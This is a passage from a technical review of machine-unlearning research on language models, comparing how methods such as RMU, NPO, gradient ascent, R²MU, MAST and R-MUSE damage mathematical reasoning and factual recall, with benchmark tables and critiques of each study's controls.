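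A recall test provides some evidence that errors compound. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to memorise a distinctive phrase about each of 60 invented authors and then applied NPO. They gave the model the first six tokens of each phrase and replaced its reasoning trace with a short neutral sentence. The model reproduced the full phrase for 37% of the invented authors. When the researchers supplied the correct phrase token by token, the model's top choice for the next token was correct 96% of the time. Both figures would fit a model that makes independent errors over a passage of about 24 tokens, since $0.96^{24}$ is 38%.

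Two results give reason to doubt that reading. When the model wrote its own trace, many failed answers repeated the opening of the phrase and then stopped, which looks more like one failure than an accumulation of slips. With a different random seed, the unlearned model completed every phrase after the same neutral sentence.

Two earlier results also count against compounding, which would cause larger losses on longer answers. RMU lowered the Llama reasoning model's score on MMLU but not on MATH-500, and forgetting one famous person generally lowered an ordinary Llama model's score more on TriviaQA than on BBH. Compounding can make existing damage look worse on long problems, but some methods evidently damage recall directly and leave each step almost as reliable as before.

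### Weights shared with the forgotten text

Unlearning can make a model less likely to say "Paris" after "The capital of France is" by removing the fact, the meaning of "capital", or the expectation that an answer follows "is". Losing either of the last two would harm much more than one fact. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) compares the direction of the weight update that unlearns "Paris" in this sentence with the direction of the updates for other sentences, using Llama-3.2-1B.

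| Sentence | Similarity to the update for "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The same fact about France, in German | 54% |
| The same fact about France, in Spanish | 48% |
| The same fact about France, in Portuguese | 4% |
| Salt contains sodium | 10% |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8% |
| The library is quiet | −1% |

A different fact stated in the same words is far closer to the original than the same fact stated in Portuguese, so the update seems to act mainly on the form of the sentence and only partly on the fact.

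The reason lies in how training computes an update. For one token, the change to a weight matrix is the product of the activations $a$ coming into the layer and the gradient $g$ coming back from the loss, so the similarity of two updates is the product of two similarities:

$$\cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) = \cos(a_1, a_2)\cdot\cos(g_1, g_2)$$

Two sentences with the same grammar and similar words produce similar activations and gradients. Similarities of 0.95 and 0.88, for instance, would give 0.84.

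The 84% is a similarity between directions, not a measured loss of memory. Sondej and Yang didn't check whether the model could still name Madrid after it forgot Paris. The similarity is also low for distant facts and almost zero for an everyday sentence, which suggests that forgetting one fact would do little harm to general skills. But small overlaps can add up. If unlearning each of a hundred facts pushes a distant fact down 8% as strongly as unlearning it directly would, and the pushes all point the same way, their total is eight times the direct push.

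Sondej and Yang then tested the explanation by removing the overlap. Their method, CIR, finds the directions in the activations and gradients that are common to many texts and deletes them before computing each update. They used it to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, stopping once the loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, gradient difference and Circuit Breakers (which disrupts the activations for forget text) lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by at most one percentage point. Even with a limit of 3%, they produced much less lasting forgetting than CIR. Shared directions evidently cause much of the damage to ordinary prose, but Sondej and Yang didn't test mathematics or any other multi-step task.

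*Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) did test mathematics. The researchers made Llama-2-7B forget 48 kinds of training text, one at a time, and ran 31 benchmarks after each. Their method alternates gradient ascent on the chosen text with ordinary training on a sample of everything else. It stops when the model predicts the chosen text as poorly as the original model predicted a scrambled version of it.

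| Text forgotten | GSM8K | BBH | TyDiQA (factual questions in several languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 39.2 | 23.7 |
| Programming problems on binary trees | 11.0 | 38.2 | 22.3 |
| Mathematics papers | 13.1 | 39.1 | 24.7 |
| Quantitative biology papers | 12.6 | 38.7 | 22.1 |
| C++ code | 17.0 | 38.7 | 24.3 |
| Books | 13.9 | 38.4 | 16.4 |
| Wikipedia | 17.4 | 38.6 | 7.1 |

Forgetting programming problems had the largest effect on arithmetic. After the model forgot any one of 17 kinds, such as sorting or recursion, its score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell to between 11.0 and 13.5. Forgetting binary trees lowered the score by a third, or about four standard errors, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only went from 45.9 to 45.8. Forgetting Wikipedia removed most of the TyDiQA score but left arithmetic unchanged. Unlearning can apparently damage arithmetic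 and factual knowledge separately.

The pattern is less clear across the other kinds of text. The GSM8K score fell in 45 of the 48 cases, and unlearning biology papers lowered it about as much as unlearning mathematics papers. Some of the loss probably comes from the unlearning procedure itself and would appear whatever the text, but the study has no run on meaningless text to show how much. The starting score was also only 16.5, so the results describe a model that could barely do these problems before unlearning.

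Forgetting one subject does more damage to closely related subjects than to distant ones. After the model forgot Wikipedia's mathematics articles, its perplexity on them rose from 5.6 to 28.1. On physics articles it rose from 5.5 to 10.6, on biology from 5.7 to 7.0, and on linguistics only from 5.9 to 6.0. One would expect this pattern if related texts share weights. But it makes the Qwen reasoning model's large loss in competition mathematics harder to explain, because that subject is distant from hazardous biology.

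### Retain sets of short or plain text

A retain set should stop damage from spreading, but only to the extent that the damage raises the loss on that set. A slip rate of about one token in 12,000 would explain the Qwen model's drop in score on MATH-500. Suppose that at each slip the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1. The loss at that token rises by about 6.9, and the average loss over all tokens rises by 0.0006. For a model whose loss on ordinary prose is around 2, that is an increase of 0.03%, which is below the strict limit of 0.1% that Sondej and Yang set for CIR.

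The loss also scores each token as a continuation of a correct passage that a person or another model wrote. When the model solves a problem, it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes. Training on finished prose from the retain set therefore gives it no practice in noticing an error and going back to correct it.

The 48 unlearning runs by Zhao, Du and colleagues support this explanation. Whenever perplexity rose on a held-out sample of general training text, they trained on 30,000 fresh examples until it returned to its original level. Their models could then predict general text about as well as before, but most still got worse at GSM8K. Sondej and Yang had a similar problem with gradient difference. Its retain training often failed to preserve performance on WikiText, or even on held-out text from the same source as the retain set.

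The type of retain loss also matters. In the gradient measurements by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, the KL penalty protected other data more strongly than ordinary training on the retain set did, while holding activations fixed, as RMU does, gave unstable protection. But even with the KL penalty, GA reduced the model's utility to zero, although the retain data closely resembled the test questions.

A poor retain set can't fully explain the damage, because it only fails to prevent damage that something else causes. The Llama models made to forget one famous person had no retain set, yet they lost less than a point on BBH with GA or NPO. Changing only the retain data would test its effect directly.

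### A controlled experiment on mathematical skill

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, ran a controlled comparison of unlearning on all of a model's weights and on a chosen subset. They tried to make each model worse at three branches of mathematics while preserving its skill in the others, so the experiment shows how damage spreads from one kind of reasoning to another, rather than from forgotten facts to reasoning. Both models had fewer than 2 billion parameters.

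They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions to 2,048 GSM8K problems, using supervised fine-tuning. They then trained a copy of the fine-tuned model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program finds its answer correct. The two versions solved 191 and 188 of 256 test problems, so differences in how they store the skill don't simply reflect a difference in ability. Fine-tuning made 73% of tokens more likely, with a clear average increase. RLVR raised some probabilities and lowered others, with an average change of almost zero.

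The forget set was 150 MATH problems in geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. The researchers tested the RLVR model on these problems, on 200 MATH problems from other branches, and on the 256 GSM8K problems. Full GA updates all the weights. The alternative, MAST, updates only 96 of the 112 attention matrices, which move information between tokens. Every run lasted 50 steps.

| Weights updated | Learning rate | GSM8K (of 256) | Targeted MATH (of 150) | Other MATH (of 200) |
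|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 188 | 45 | 77 |
| All | 0.000003 | 184 | 42 | 80 |
| All | 0.000005 | 172 | 22 | 56 |
| All | 0.000007 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| Selected | 0.000003 | 188 | 41 | 79 |
| Selected | 0.000005 | 190 | 37 | 76 |
| Selected | 0.000007 | 185 | 37 | 78 |
| Selected | 0.00001 | 182 | 28 | 71 |
| Selected | 0.000015 | 58 | 2 | 12 |

At the middle learning rate, full GA lowered the score on untargeted MATH by 10.5 points and on GSM8K by 6.25. A rate 40% lower barely removed anything, and a rate 40% higher destroyed the model.

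MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, from 38.1% to 37.6%, which is consistent with damaged reasoning and intact knowledge. However, the model started 13 points above chance, and with only 1,000 questions an unpaired comparison has a standard error of about 2 points, so the test could have missed a considerable loss of knowledge. The losses were smallest on MMLU, where the model writes no steps, larger on GSM8K, and largest on the harder MATH problems. This order would be expected if errors compound across steps, but also if the tasks share weights with the forgotten material, because the losses also increase with closeness to the forget set.

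MAST did much less damage than full GA, but at the middle rate it also removed much less of what it targeted, losing 8 targeted problems compared with 23 for full GA. MAST's result at 0.00001 allows a fairer comparison, since it lost 17 targeted problems there. It also lost 6 problems on each of the other two tests, while full GA lost 21 on untargeted MATH and 16 on GSM8K. MAST's targeted loss at the middle rate varied with the random seed. It was 8 problems in two runs and 4 in a third.

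Zhou and colleagues chose the matrices with a score that multiplies three terms:

$$s = \rho \cdot \log(1 + \lVert \Delta \rVert^2) \cdot (1 + |c|)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change that RLVR made to the matrix, $\rho$ is the share of that change outside the matrix's main directions, and $c$ is the cosine between the change and the forget gradient. Overall, $\rho$ was 0.9998 and the cosine was 0.005, so unless individual matrices differ a lot from these figures, the score is effectively the size of the change. The selection included all 56 query and output matrices. These are several times larger than the key and value matrices in this model, and a larger matrix tends to have a larger total change.

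The ranking seems to matter only a little, based on a control that updated 96 attention matrices picked at random. At about the same level of forgetting, random selection scored 182 to 186 on GSM8K, compared with 190 for MAST. The difference of 2.3 points was statistically significant. Full GA scored lower than both, at 172, but it also caused more forgetting. Most of MAST's advantage therefore probably comes from leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Updating only the 64 lowest-ranked attention matrices left targeted MATH at 44 of 150, so those matrices contribute little to forgetting at this strength.

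Adding a standard retain loss to full GA didn't help, because it protected the targeted skill along with the others. GSM8K stayed at 187 and untargeted MATH at 74, but targeted MATH fell only from 45 to 44. This makes sense if geometry and algebra problems depend on many of the same weights, and it may be less of a problem when the forget set is a list of facts.

Applying NPO to all the weights left GSM8K at 168, untargeted MATH at 54 and targeted MATH at 23, about the same as GA. NPO shrinks its updates as the forget solutions become less likely, so it should have done better if runaway updates caused the damage. However, this inference depends on how the code computes NPO's ratio. Under GA, the log-probability of the forget solutions fell by 0.143 per token. If the ratio uses the total probability of a 200-token solution, NPO's updates would have shrunk to almost nothing long before a fall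 of that size. If the code instead averages over tokens, the ratio is 0.87 and NPO's weight at the study's β of 0.5 is 0.96, so NPO would have been almost identical to GA. The paper doesn't specify which version it uses, so the comparison is only weak evidence against the runaway-update explanation.

The study also found that two measures of forgetting can give opposite results. Full GA made the tokens of the correct solution less likely, but made those of the final answer more than twice as likely on average. MAST produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. For all eight problems that MAST made the model fail, the solution had become less likely but the final answer had not. If the researchers scored the final answer with the correct solution already provided, these results suggest that the model could still read the answer off correct working but had become worse at producing that working.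 An audit based only on the probability of the final answer would not detect any forgetting.

MAST worked less well on the second model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which lost 6 points on targeted MATH and 8.5 on untargeted MATH, although its GSM8K score rose slightly. With full GA at a lower learning rate, the model lost 5.3 points on targeted MATH, 14 on untargeted MATH and 10.9 on GSM8K. Selecting weights reduced the damage here but didn't confine it to the target.

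### Unlearning a single reasoning step

Unlearning even one sentence can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) examines a test that uses unlearning to check whether a model relies on the steps it writes. The test uses NPO and a KL retain term to make the model unlearn one step of a written solution, then has it answer the question without writing any steps. If the answer changes, researchers using the test conclude that the model was relying on that step.

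Mitsuhashi and colleagues added two controls. In one, the model unlearned an irrelevant sentence of similar length from another question. In the other, it unlearned the original step with its words shuffled. The table gives the share of questions whose answer changed, averaged over four question-answering datasets.

| Llama model | Real step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
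| 8 billion | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70 billion | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

Unlearning the irrelevant sentence had about 60% of the effect of unlearning the real step on the 8-billion-parameter model, and over 90% on the largest model. Most of the changed answers are therefore weak evidence about the content of the step. On the two smaller models, shuffling the words mattered only slightly more than changing the subject, so the general disturbance from unlearning was larger than any effect of the particular words.

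These percentages overstate the effect of a single update. The researchers unlearned each step separately, checked the answer after each of five rounds, and counted a question as changed if any check gave a different answer. A five-step solution therefore gets 25 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of showing a change, 22% of questions would count as changed. Longer solutions also produced higher scores under both controls, as expected with this counting method. When the researchers checked other questions from the same dataset after a single unlearning run, usually at least 95% of the answers stayed the same.

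The study doesn't measure damage to written reasoning, because the model answers without writing out its steps and a changed answer can be a correction. But the same control would be useful in studies that do measure this damage. If a model that forgets hazardous biology and a copy that forgets an equal amount of irrelevant text lose the same number of points on MATH-500, the unlearning procedure caused the loss, not the missing biology.

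## Reasoning data in the retain set

If a poor retain set is part of the problem, adding reasoning traces to it should reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues tested this with R²MU, their extension of RMU to reasoning models. One model scored 0% on MATH-500 after unlearning without mathematics traces in the retain data, and 84.2% after unlearning with them. The choice of retain data can evidently matter a lot, but R²MU also adds a second forget loss, which causes much of the damage that the traces prevent.

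### How R²MU works

RMU often left hazardous knowledge in the reasoning trace. In one example, the model concludes in its trace that option B is correct, yet answers A. To measure these leaks, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini read each trace. They counted a leak if the trace added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one. After RMU, 19.7% of the Llama model's traces and 31.2% of the Qwen model's traces still contained leaks.

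R²MU therefore works on the traces directly:

1. It splits each forget text into segments of equal length.
2. It puts an opening think tag before each segment, which prompts the model to write a reasoning trace about it.
3. It pushes the activations for these traces towards a random vector, as RMU does for the forget text itself.
4. It holds the activations for a set of mathematics traces at their original values.

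The mathematics traces come from LIMO, a collection of multi-step problems with solutions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the traces for the $N$ segments of a forget text, the two new losses are

$$\ell_{\text{trace}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert M_\theta(r_i) - c\,u\rVert^2\right], \qquad \ell_{\text{LIMO}} = \mathbb{E}_{r \in \text{LIMO}}\left[\lVert M_\theta(r) - M_0(r)\rVert^2\right]$$

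and the full objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f + \gamma\,\ell_r + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{trace}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{LIMO}}$$

The first two terms are plain RMU, with WikiText as the retain set, weighted by $\gamma$. The weight $\alpha$ controls how strongly the method scrambles traces about the forgotten subject, and $\beta$ controls how strongly it protects the mathematics traces. Wang and colleagues searched values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 2.

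It makes sense that the trace loss would be dangerous without LIMO, because a trace about a virus and a trace about an equation share much of their wording, such as "Okay, so I need to figure out" and "wait". If the two also produce similar activations, pushing the virus trace's activations towards a random vector will also move the equation trace's. The LIMO retain loss penalizes this change, but the WikiText retain loss hardly does because WikiText contains no such traces.

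The LIMO loss is zero for the original model, so it can only keep the model close to the original. Ordinary training on LIMO could hide damage by reteaching the model mathematics. A high MATH-500 score after R²MU is therefore better evidence that the original ability survived than the same score after ordinary training would be.

### The ablation

Wang and colleagues used R²MU to remove hazardous knowledge, both with and without the LIMO loss. The second column of the table gives the share of traces that leaked, and the third gives accuracy on the hazardous questions.

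| Model and method | Leaks | Hazardous | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 33.3% | 86.0% | 38.9% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 26.0% | 86.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| R²MU without LIMO | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 45.6% |
| R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 84.2% | 40.4% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
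| Qwen-14B, before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 53.3% | 93.8% | 50.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.9% | 40.5% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU without LIMO | 0.8% | 31.0% | 6.7% | 26.2% | 17.7% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
| R²MU | 0% | 30.7% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 48.0% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

With LIMO, the Llama model's reasoning average is within 0.2 points of its original value. The Qwen model's average falls by 2.7 points, which is well within the noise, and its MATH-500 score falls by 2.8 points, or 1.7 standard errors. A small loss in mathematics is possible, but it would be far less than the 21 points that the Qwen model lost with plain RMU.

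Adding LIMO changed MMLU scores by less than a point on both models, and the scores remained well below the original with or without it. With plain RMU, the Qwen model lost 29% of its above-chance reasoning score and 11% of its above-chance MMLU score. With R²MU, it lost about 5% and 10%, so it no longer lost more reasoning than knowledge, and only the MMLU loss is clearly larger than random variation. Whether reasoning suffers more than recall can therefore depend on what the retain set contains.

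Without LIMO, the Qwen model scored 17.7% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing. Many of its answers were therefore probably unreadable, like the Llama model's.

The study didn't test LIMO without the trace loss, so it doesn't show directly how much the mathematics traces help an ordinary unlearning method. The Qwen results give a partial answer. Adding the trace loss to RMU lowered the MATH-500 score from 72.9% to 26.2%, and adding LIMO as well raised it to 91.0%. That is 18 points above plain RMU, or almost eight standard errors. Unless scrambling traces about viruses improves mathematics, which seems unlikely, LIMO must also have prevented some of the damage RMU does on its own. The Llama results can't test this, because plain RMU hadn't lowered that model's MATH-500 score.

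### The weight on LIMO and the safety data

Varying $\beta$, the weight on LIMO, gives further evidence that the LIMO loss itself protects the model. On the Llama model, the MATH-500 score rose from 40.0% at $\beta = 0.25$ to 84.2% at $\beta = 1$, an increase Wang and colleagues describe as steady. Increasing the other weight, $\alpha$, brought leaks close to zero, but very large values sharply lowered the MATH-500 score. They found the best balance with both weights at 1.

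These settings may not carry over to other models, because the right balance depends on how strongly the two losses conflict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the additional term complicates tuning. They used MATH-500 to show the effect of the weights, so if they chose the weights from these results, the final score is slightly too favourable.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they applied R²MU to a second forget set, the STAR-1 safety data, again with LIMO as the reasoning data to retain. Plain RMU had also damaged the Qwen model when applied to STAR-1. The safety rate in the table is the share of responses that an automatic classifier judged safe, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

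| Model and method | Safety rate | MATH-500 | Reasoning average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, before unlearning | 51.7% | 86.0% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| RMU | 63.6% | 85.4% | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| R²MU | 84.0% | 83.8% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Qwen-14B, before unlearning | 60.1% | 93.8% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| RMU | 69.8% | 72.2% | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| R²MU | 85.8% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 68.6% |

On the Qwen model, R²MU scores 21 points higher than RMU on MATH-500 and almost the same on MMLU. The hazardous-knowledge experiment showed the same pattern, but this experiment has no run without LIMO. The safety gains are harder to interpret because R²MU tends to produce garbled text on forget prompts, which a harmful-content classifier would probably label as safe.

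### Results from another research group

Li, Chen and Ding ran R²MU on the R-TOFU questions about invented authors. They don't name the reasoning data they used, but it was presumably LIMO, since they took R²MU's settings from the released code. The table gives each loss as a share of the score above chance.

| Authors forgotten | GSM8K | Share lost | MMLU | Share lost | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
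| None | 61.7% | – | 51.9% | – | 52 |
| 1% | 49.2% | 20% | 37.0% | 55% | 185 |
| 5% | 57.5% | 7% | 48.3% | 13% | 58 |
| 10% | 56.6% | 8% | 48.7% | 12% | 57 |

It is unclear which model some of Li, Chen and Ding's other runs started from, but that matters less here because these runs must have started from a model that could already do arithmetic. The released R-TOFU model scored zero on GSM8K, and a loss that holds activations in place couldn't have taught it arithmetic.

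All three GSM8K losses exceed two standard errors, and the loss at 1% exceeds six. Including reasoning data in the retain set therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps all of its arithmetic ability. But in all three cases the model lost a larger share of its MMLU score than of its GSM8K score, as in Wang and colleagues' results with R²MU.

Oddly, forgetting the fewest authors did the most harm, even though the model didn't forget more thoroughly in that run. R-TOFU's score for forgetting in answers was 0.49 when the model had to forget 1% of the authors and 0.51 when it had to forget 10%. Li, Chen and Ding tried two learning rates, 0.00005 and 0.000075, and chose the checkpoint with the best validation performance, so a higher rate or a longer run may have done the additional damage. Perplexity on ordinary prose also more than tripled, so the damage wasn't specific to reasoning.

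In their experiment on real public figures, R²MU reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy on the retained questions from 79% to 70%, while none of the GA, NPO or refusal methods kept it above 50%. On the newer DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, R²MU reduced it from 78% to 26%, about the same as the 25% accuracy on the forgotten questions. The model also stopped producing a usable reasoning trace. R²MU's retain data failed to protect this model, at least with settings designed for other models.

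Maccoby and Wang also ran R²MU from its released code, but their utility score doesn't include mathematics, so it can't show whether LIMO protects mathematical ability.

### What mathematics traces protect

LIMO contains only mathematics, and so do two of Wang and colleagues' three reasoning tests. The third, GPQA Diamond, is the best available check on whether the protection extends beyond mathematics. When the aim was to remove hazardous knowledge, the Qwen model scored 40.5% on GPQA after RMU and 48.0% after R²MU. With STAR-1, it scored 35.4% and 48.0%. The first gain is only 1.5 standard errors, but the average of the two gains is nearly three. Mathematics traces therefore seem to help with science questions.

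This doesn't necessarily mean that scientific and mathematical reasoning are the same skill. GPQA's physics questions involve calculation, which LIMO covers. Answering GPQA questions also depends on general abilities, such as writing a coherent trace, ending it and stating an answer option. LIMO could protect these abilities without protecting anything specific to chemistry or biology.

Yan and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since R²MU lowered their model's score more on BBH than on MATH-500. However, they did not test R²MU without LIMO, which might have prevented a much larger drop on BBH. The model's starting scores on the two tests also differed, and the tests require answers of different lengths.

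Reasoning data in the retain set clearly protects knowledge less than it protects reasoning. MMLU scores hardly changed when Wang and colleagues added LIMO, and they fell more than GSM8K scores in Li, Chen and Ding's runs. Most plausibly, mathematics traces protect mathematical ability best, somewhat protect the general ability to write long solutions, and do little to protect factual knowledge.

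Testing this would require separate retain sets of mathematics, logic, code and planning traces, and testing the model in all four subjects after each run. If a model trained with mathematics traces did as well at planning as one trained with planning traces, the protection would be general. Wang and colleagues tested neither code nor planning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues included mathematics and programming problems in the retain set when they made models forget algorithms, but they tested only those two subjects, so their results don't show transfer to others.

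### Protecting directions in the activations

*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* introduces R-MUSE, which steers the model's activations during generation and leaves its weights unchanged. R-MUSE uses the retain set to identify the activation directions that matter for reasoning, then tries to avoid steering along them.

R-MUSE first finds a direction in the model's activations that leads from recalling a forgotten fact towards refusing to answer. It compares the activations of the model's original outputs with those of outputs that contain a refusal. It averages over the reasoning trace and the answer separately so that the result reflects both. The main direction is $v$.

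For each retain example, R-MUSE then obtains two answers, one with the prompt "Let us think step by step" and one with a prompt asking for a direct answer in one sentence. The difference between the two answers' average activations gives one vector per example. R-MUSE uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which these vectors vary, and keeps enough of them to account for 80% of the variation as the protected subspace.

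If the columns of $U$ are the protected directions, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ picks out the part of any vector that lies in the subspace. R-MUSE removes that part from the steering direction:

$$\hat v = \frac{(I-P)\,v}{\lVert (I-P)\,v\rVert}$$

R-MUSE also has a gate that controls whether it steers. The gate computes $\lVert Ph\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$, where $h$ is the activations at the end of the question and $Ph$ is their protected part. If this ratio is at least 0.85, the model answers without steering. Otherwise, R-MUSE rotates the activations towards $\hat v$, by a larger angle the further they are from those of a typical refusal.

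The table compares Qwen-2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with and without this protection after unlearning 5% of the profiles. The leakage score measures how often traces contain facts about the person, so it should be low for forgotten people and high for everyone else.

| Test and people | Before unlearning | R-MUSE without protection | R-MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, forgotten | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.5% |
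| Multiple choice, retained | 54.1% | 34.0% | 54.0% |
| Multiple choice, celebrities | 60.8% | 37.0% | 60.4% |
| Fill in the blank, forgotten | 28.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Fill in the blank, retained | 30.0% | 17.0% | 29.8% |
| Fill in the blank, celebrities | 20.0% | 11.0% | 19.9% |
| Trace leakage, forgotten | 82.4% | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| Trace leakage, retained | 69.8% | 38.0% | 69.5% |
| Trace leakage, celebrities | 78.5% | 47.0% | 78.1% |

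Without protection, the steering affected everyone about equally. With protection, the model's scores on retained people and celebrities stayed within half a point of the original. The paper's score for retained reasoning was also higher, although it depends partly on recall.

The comparison can't show whether protecting the directions works, because the unprotected version lacks both the subspace projection and the gate. The gate alone could explain most of the results. If it correctly identified questions about retained people, R-MUSE would not alter those answers and the scores would hardly change. Testing a version with the gate but no projection would show whether the projection also helps.

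There is also a mathematical reason to doubt how much the projection protects. Rotating activations towards a direction outside the subspace necessarily shrinks the part inside it. The *Supplemental Material* proves that the protected part, relative to the whole, becomes

$$\frac{\lVert P\tilde h\rVert}{\lVert \tilde h\rVert} = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\,\phi)}{\sin \phi}\cdot\frac{\lVert Ph\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

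where $\tilde h$ is the result of steering, $\phi$ is the angle between $h$ and $\hat v$, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of that angle through which R-MUSE rotates. At an angle of 90°, a half rotation shrinks the protected part by 29%, and a full rotation removes it entirely. Simply adding a multiple of $\hat v$ would have left it unchanged. Because R-MUSE keeps the total length of the activations fixed, anything it adds outside the subspace has to come at the expense of what is inside. The protected directions do keep their proportions relative to one another, which may be enough for small rotations.

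The description of the gate also contains a contradiction. According to the formula, raising the threshold should increase steering, since more questions fall below it. But the paper reports that forgetting fails at thresholds of 0.95 and above because the gate blocks most steering. Either the formula or the explanation must be reversed. Results were stable at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9.

The protected subspace also may not represent reasoning. Step-by-step answers differ from direct ones in length, vocabulary and layout, and the subspace could mainly capture these differences rather than the inferences in the answers. All of the test questions are about people's profiles, so the results can't show whether R-MUSE preserves the ability to solve a long mathematics problem.

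The same paper found that R²MU severely damaged reasoning about images and text. This may not be a fair test of reasoning data in the retain set, because the *Supplemental Material* describes extending R²MU's forget loss to the image-processing part of the model but doesn't mention LIMO or any multimodal replacement. Without such data, this version would resemble the one that reduced the Llama model's reasoning scores to zero.

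### Choosing the retain data

LIMO differs from WikiText in subject, length, format and source, so replacing one with the other doesn't show which difference matters. Research on ordinary retain sets suggests some possibilities, though most of it tests knowledge rather than long reasoning.

The most obvious way to choose retain data is by subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) combines text close to the forget set with general text. For hazardous knowledge, it uses harmless academic writing plus WikiText, and for TOFU, it uses text about other fictional authors plus general knowledge. A reasoning version could add reasoning traces about harmless biology to LIMO. These traces might protect both the knowledge that models lose under R²MU, as measured by MMLU, and their ability to reason with it.

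Any such selection favours some subjects over others. *SHRED* (2026) argues that anchoring a model to a retain set introduces the biases of the set's domain, and proposes a method that needs none. With LIMO, the bias would be towards mathematics. But *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) gives some reason to expect transfer between subjects. The researchers retained questions from either language science or social science and tested the model on the other. After four rounds of unlearning, their method had an average score of 0.814, compared with 0.693 for the best alternative. However, these two subjects are much closer to each other than algebra is to planning.

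The number of distinct examples may matter less than expected. *RA²* (2026) cut a retain set of 500 WikiText examples to as few as 25, repeating them so that the model saw the same total number. MMLU was 56.6% with 500 examples, 52.9% with 250 and 56.0% with 25, so it didn't fall steadily as the set shrank. If the test used all 14,000 or so MMLU questions, sampling noise can't explain a gap of almost four points, so the gap must come from the choice of examples or chance differences in training. Differences of a point or two between single unlearning runs therefore mean little, even on a large benchmark.

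That experiment used short prose and didn't measure reasoning. Twenty-five mathematics traces would cover far fewer kinds of problems than LIMO does, and a model might preserve its activations on those traces without preserving them on others.

The length limit on retain examples may also matter. Wang and colleagues cut WikiText examples to 512 tokens but don't give a limit for LIMO. Li, Chen and Ding set a maximum of 1,024 tokens for R²MU. If this applied to the mathematics traces, a 3,000-token solution would lose its last two thirds, which is often where a model checks its result and decides to stop. A test on GSM8K might miss the problem because its solutions are short, but using MATH-500 to compare models trained on full and shortened traces would reveal it.

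The source of the traces may also matter. LIMO's traces come from DeepSeek-R1, and both models that Wang and colleagues tested had learned from R1's solutions, so their own traces probably resemble LIMO's. R-MUSE instead takes its step-by-step answers from the model it will steer. R²MU could do something similar by having the model solve mathematics problems before unlearning and using its correct solutions as retain data. This might help the newer DeepSeek model that lost its trace, since that model learned from a later version of R1, but an unsuitable layer or learning rate could equally explain the failure.

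There is also more than one way to hold the model in place. R²MU penalises every change to the activations by its squared length, $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. A KL penalty on output probabilities would instead give approximately

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

for a small change $\delta$ at one position, where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to changes in each direction. Two changes of equal length can have very different effects. One might turn a 7 into an 8 in a calculation, and the other might do nothing. R²MU's loss treats them alike, whereas the KL penalty concentrates on the first. On the other hand, the KL penalty on next-token probabilities can miss a change that only affects later steps. Matching the activations has the advantage that if the later layers stay fixed, identical activations guarantee identical output.

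Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that a KL penalty protected other data more reliably than holding activations fixed did, but they tested on TOFU, not on mathematics. A third option is ordinary training on the text of the traces, which can restore a lost skill but also pulls the model towards the style of whoever wrote them. The R²MU paper reports no comparison of these three losses on LIMO.

The extra effort of including reasoning data in the retain set is unlikely to decide whether it is used. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of between 150 and 3,800 examples for four benchmarks and notes that collecting suitable data delays each removal. This delay is a problem when the data has to resemble the forget set, but a general collection of reasoning traces can be reused for many removal requests. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe R²MU's additional training overhead as slight.

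### Does protecting reasoning weaken forgetting?

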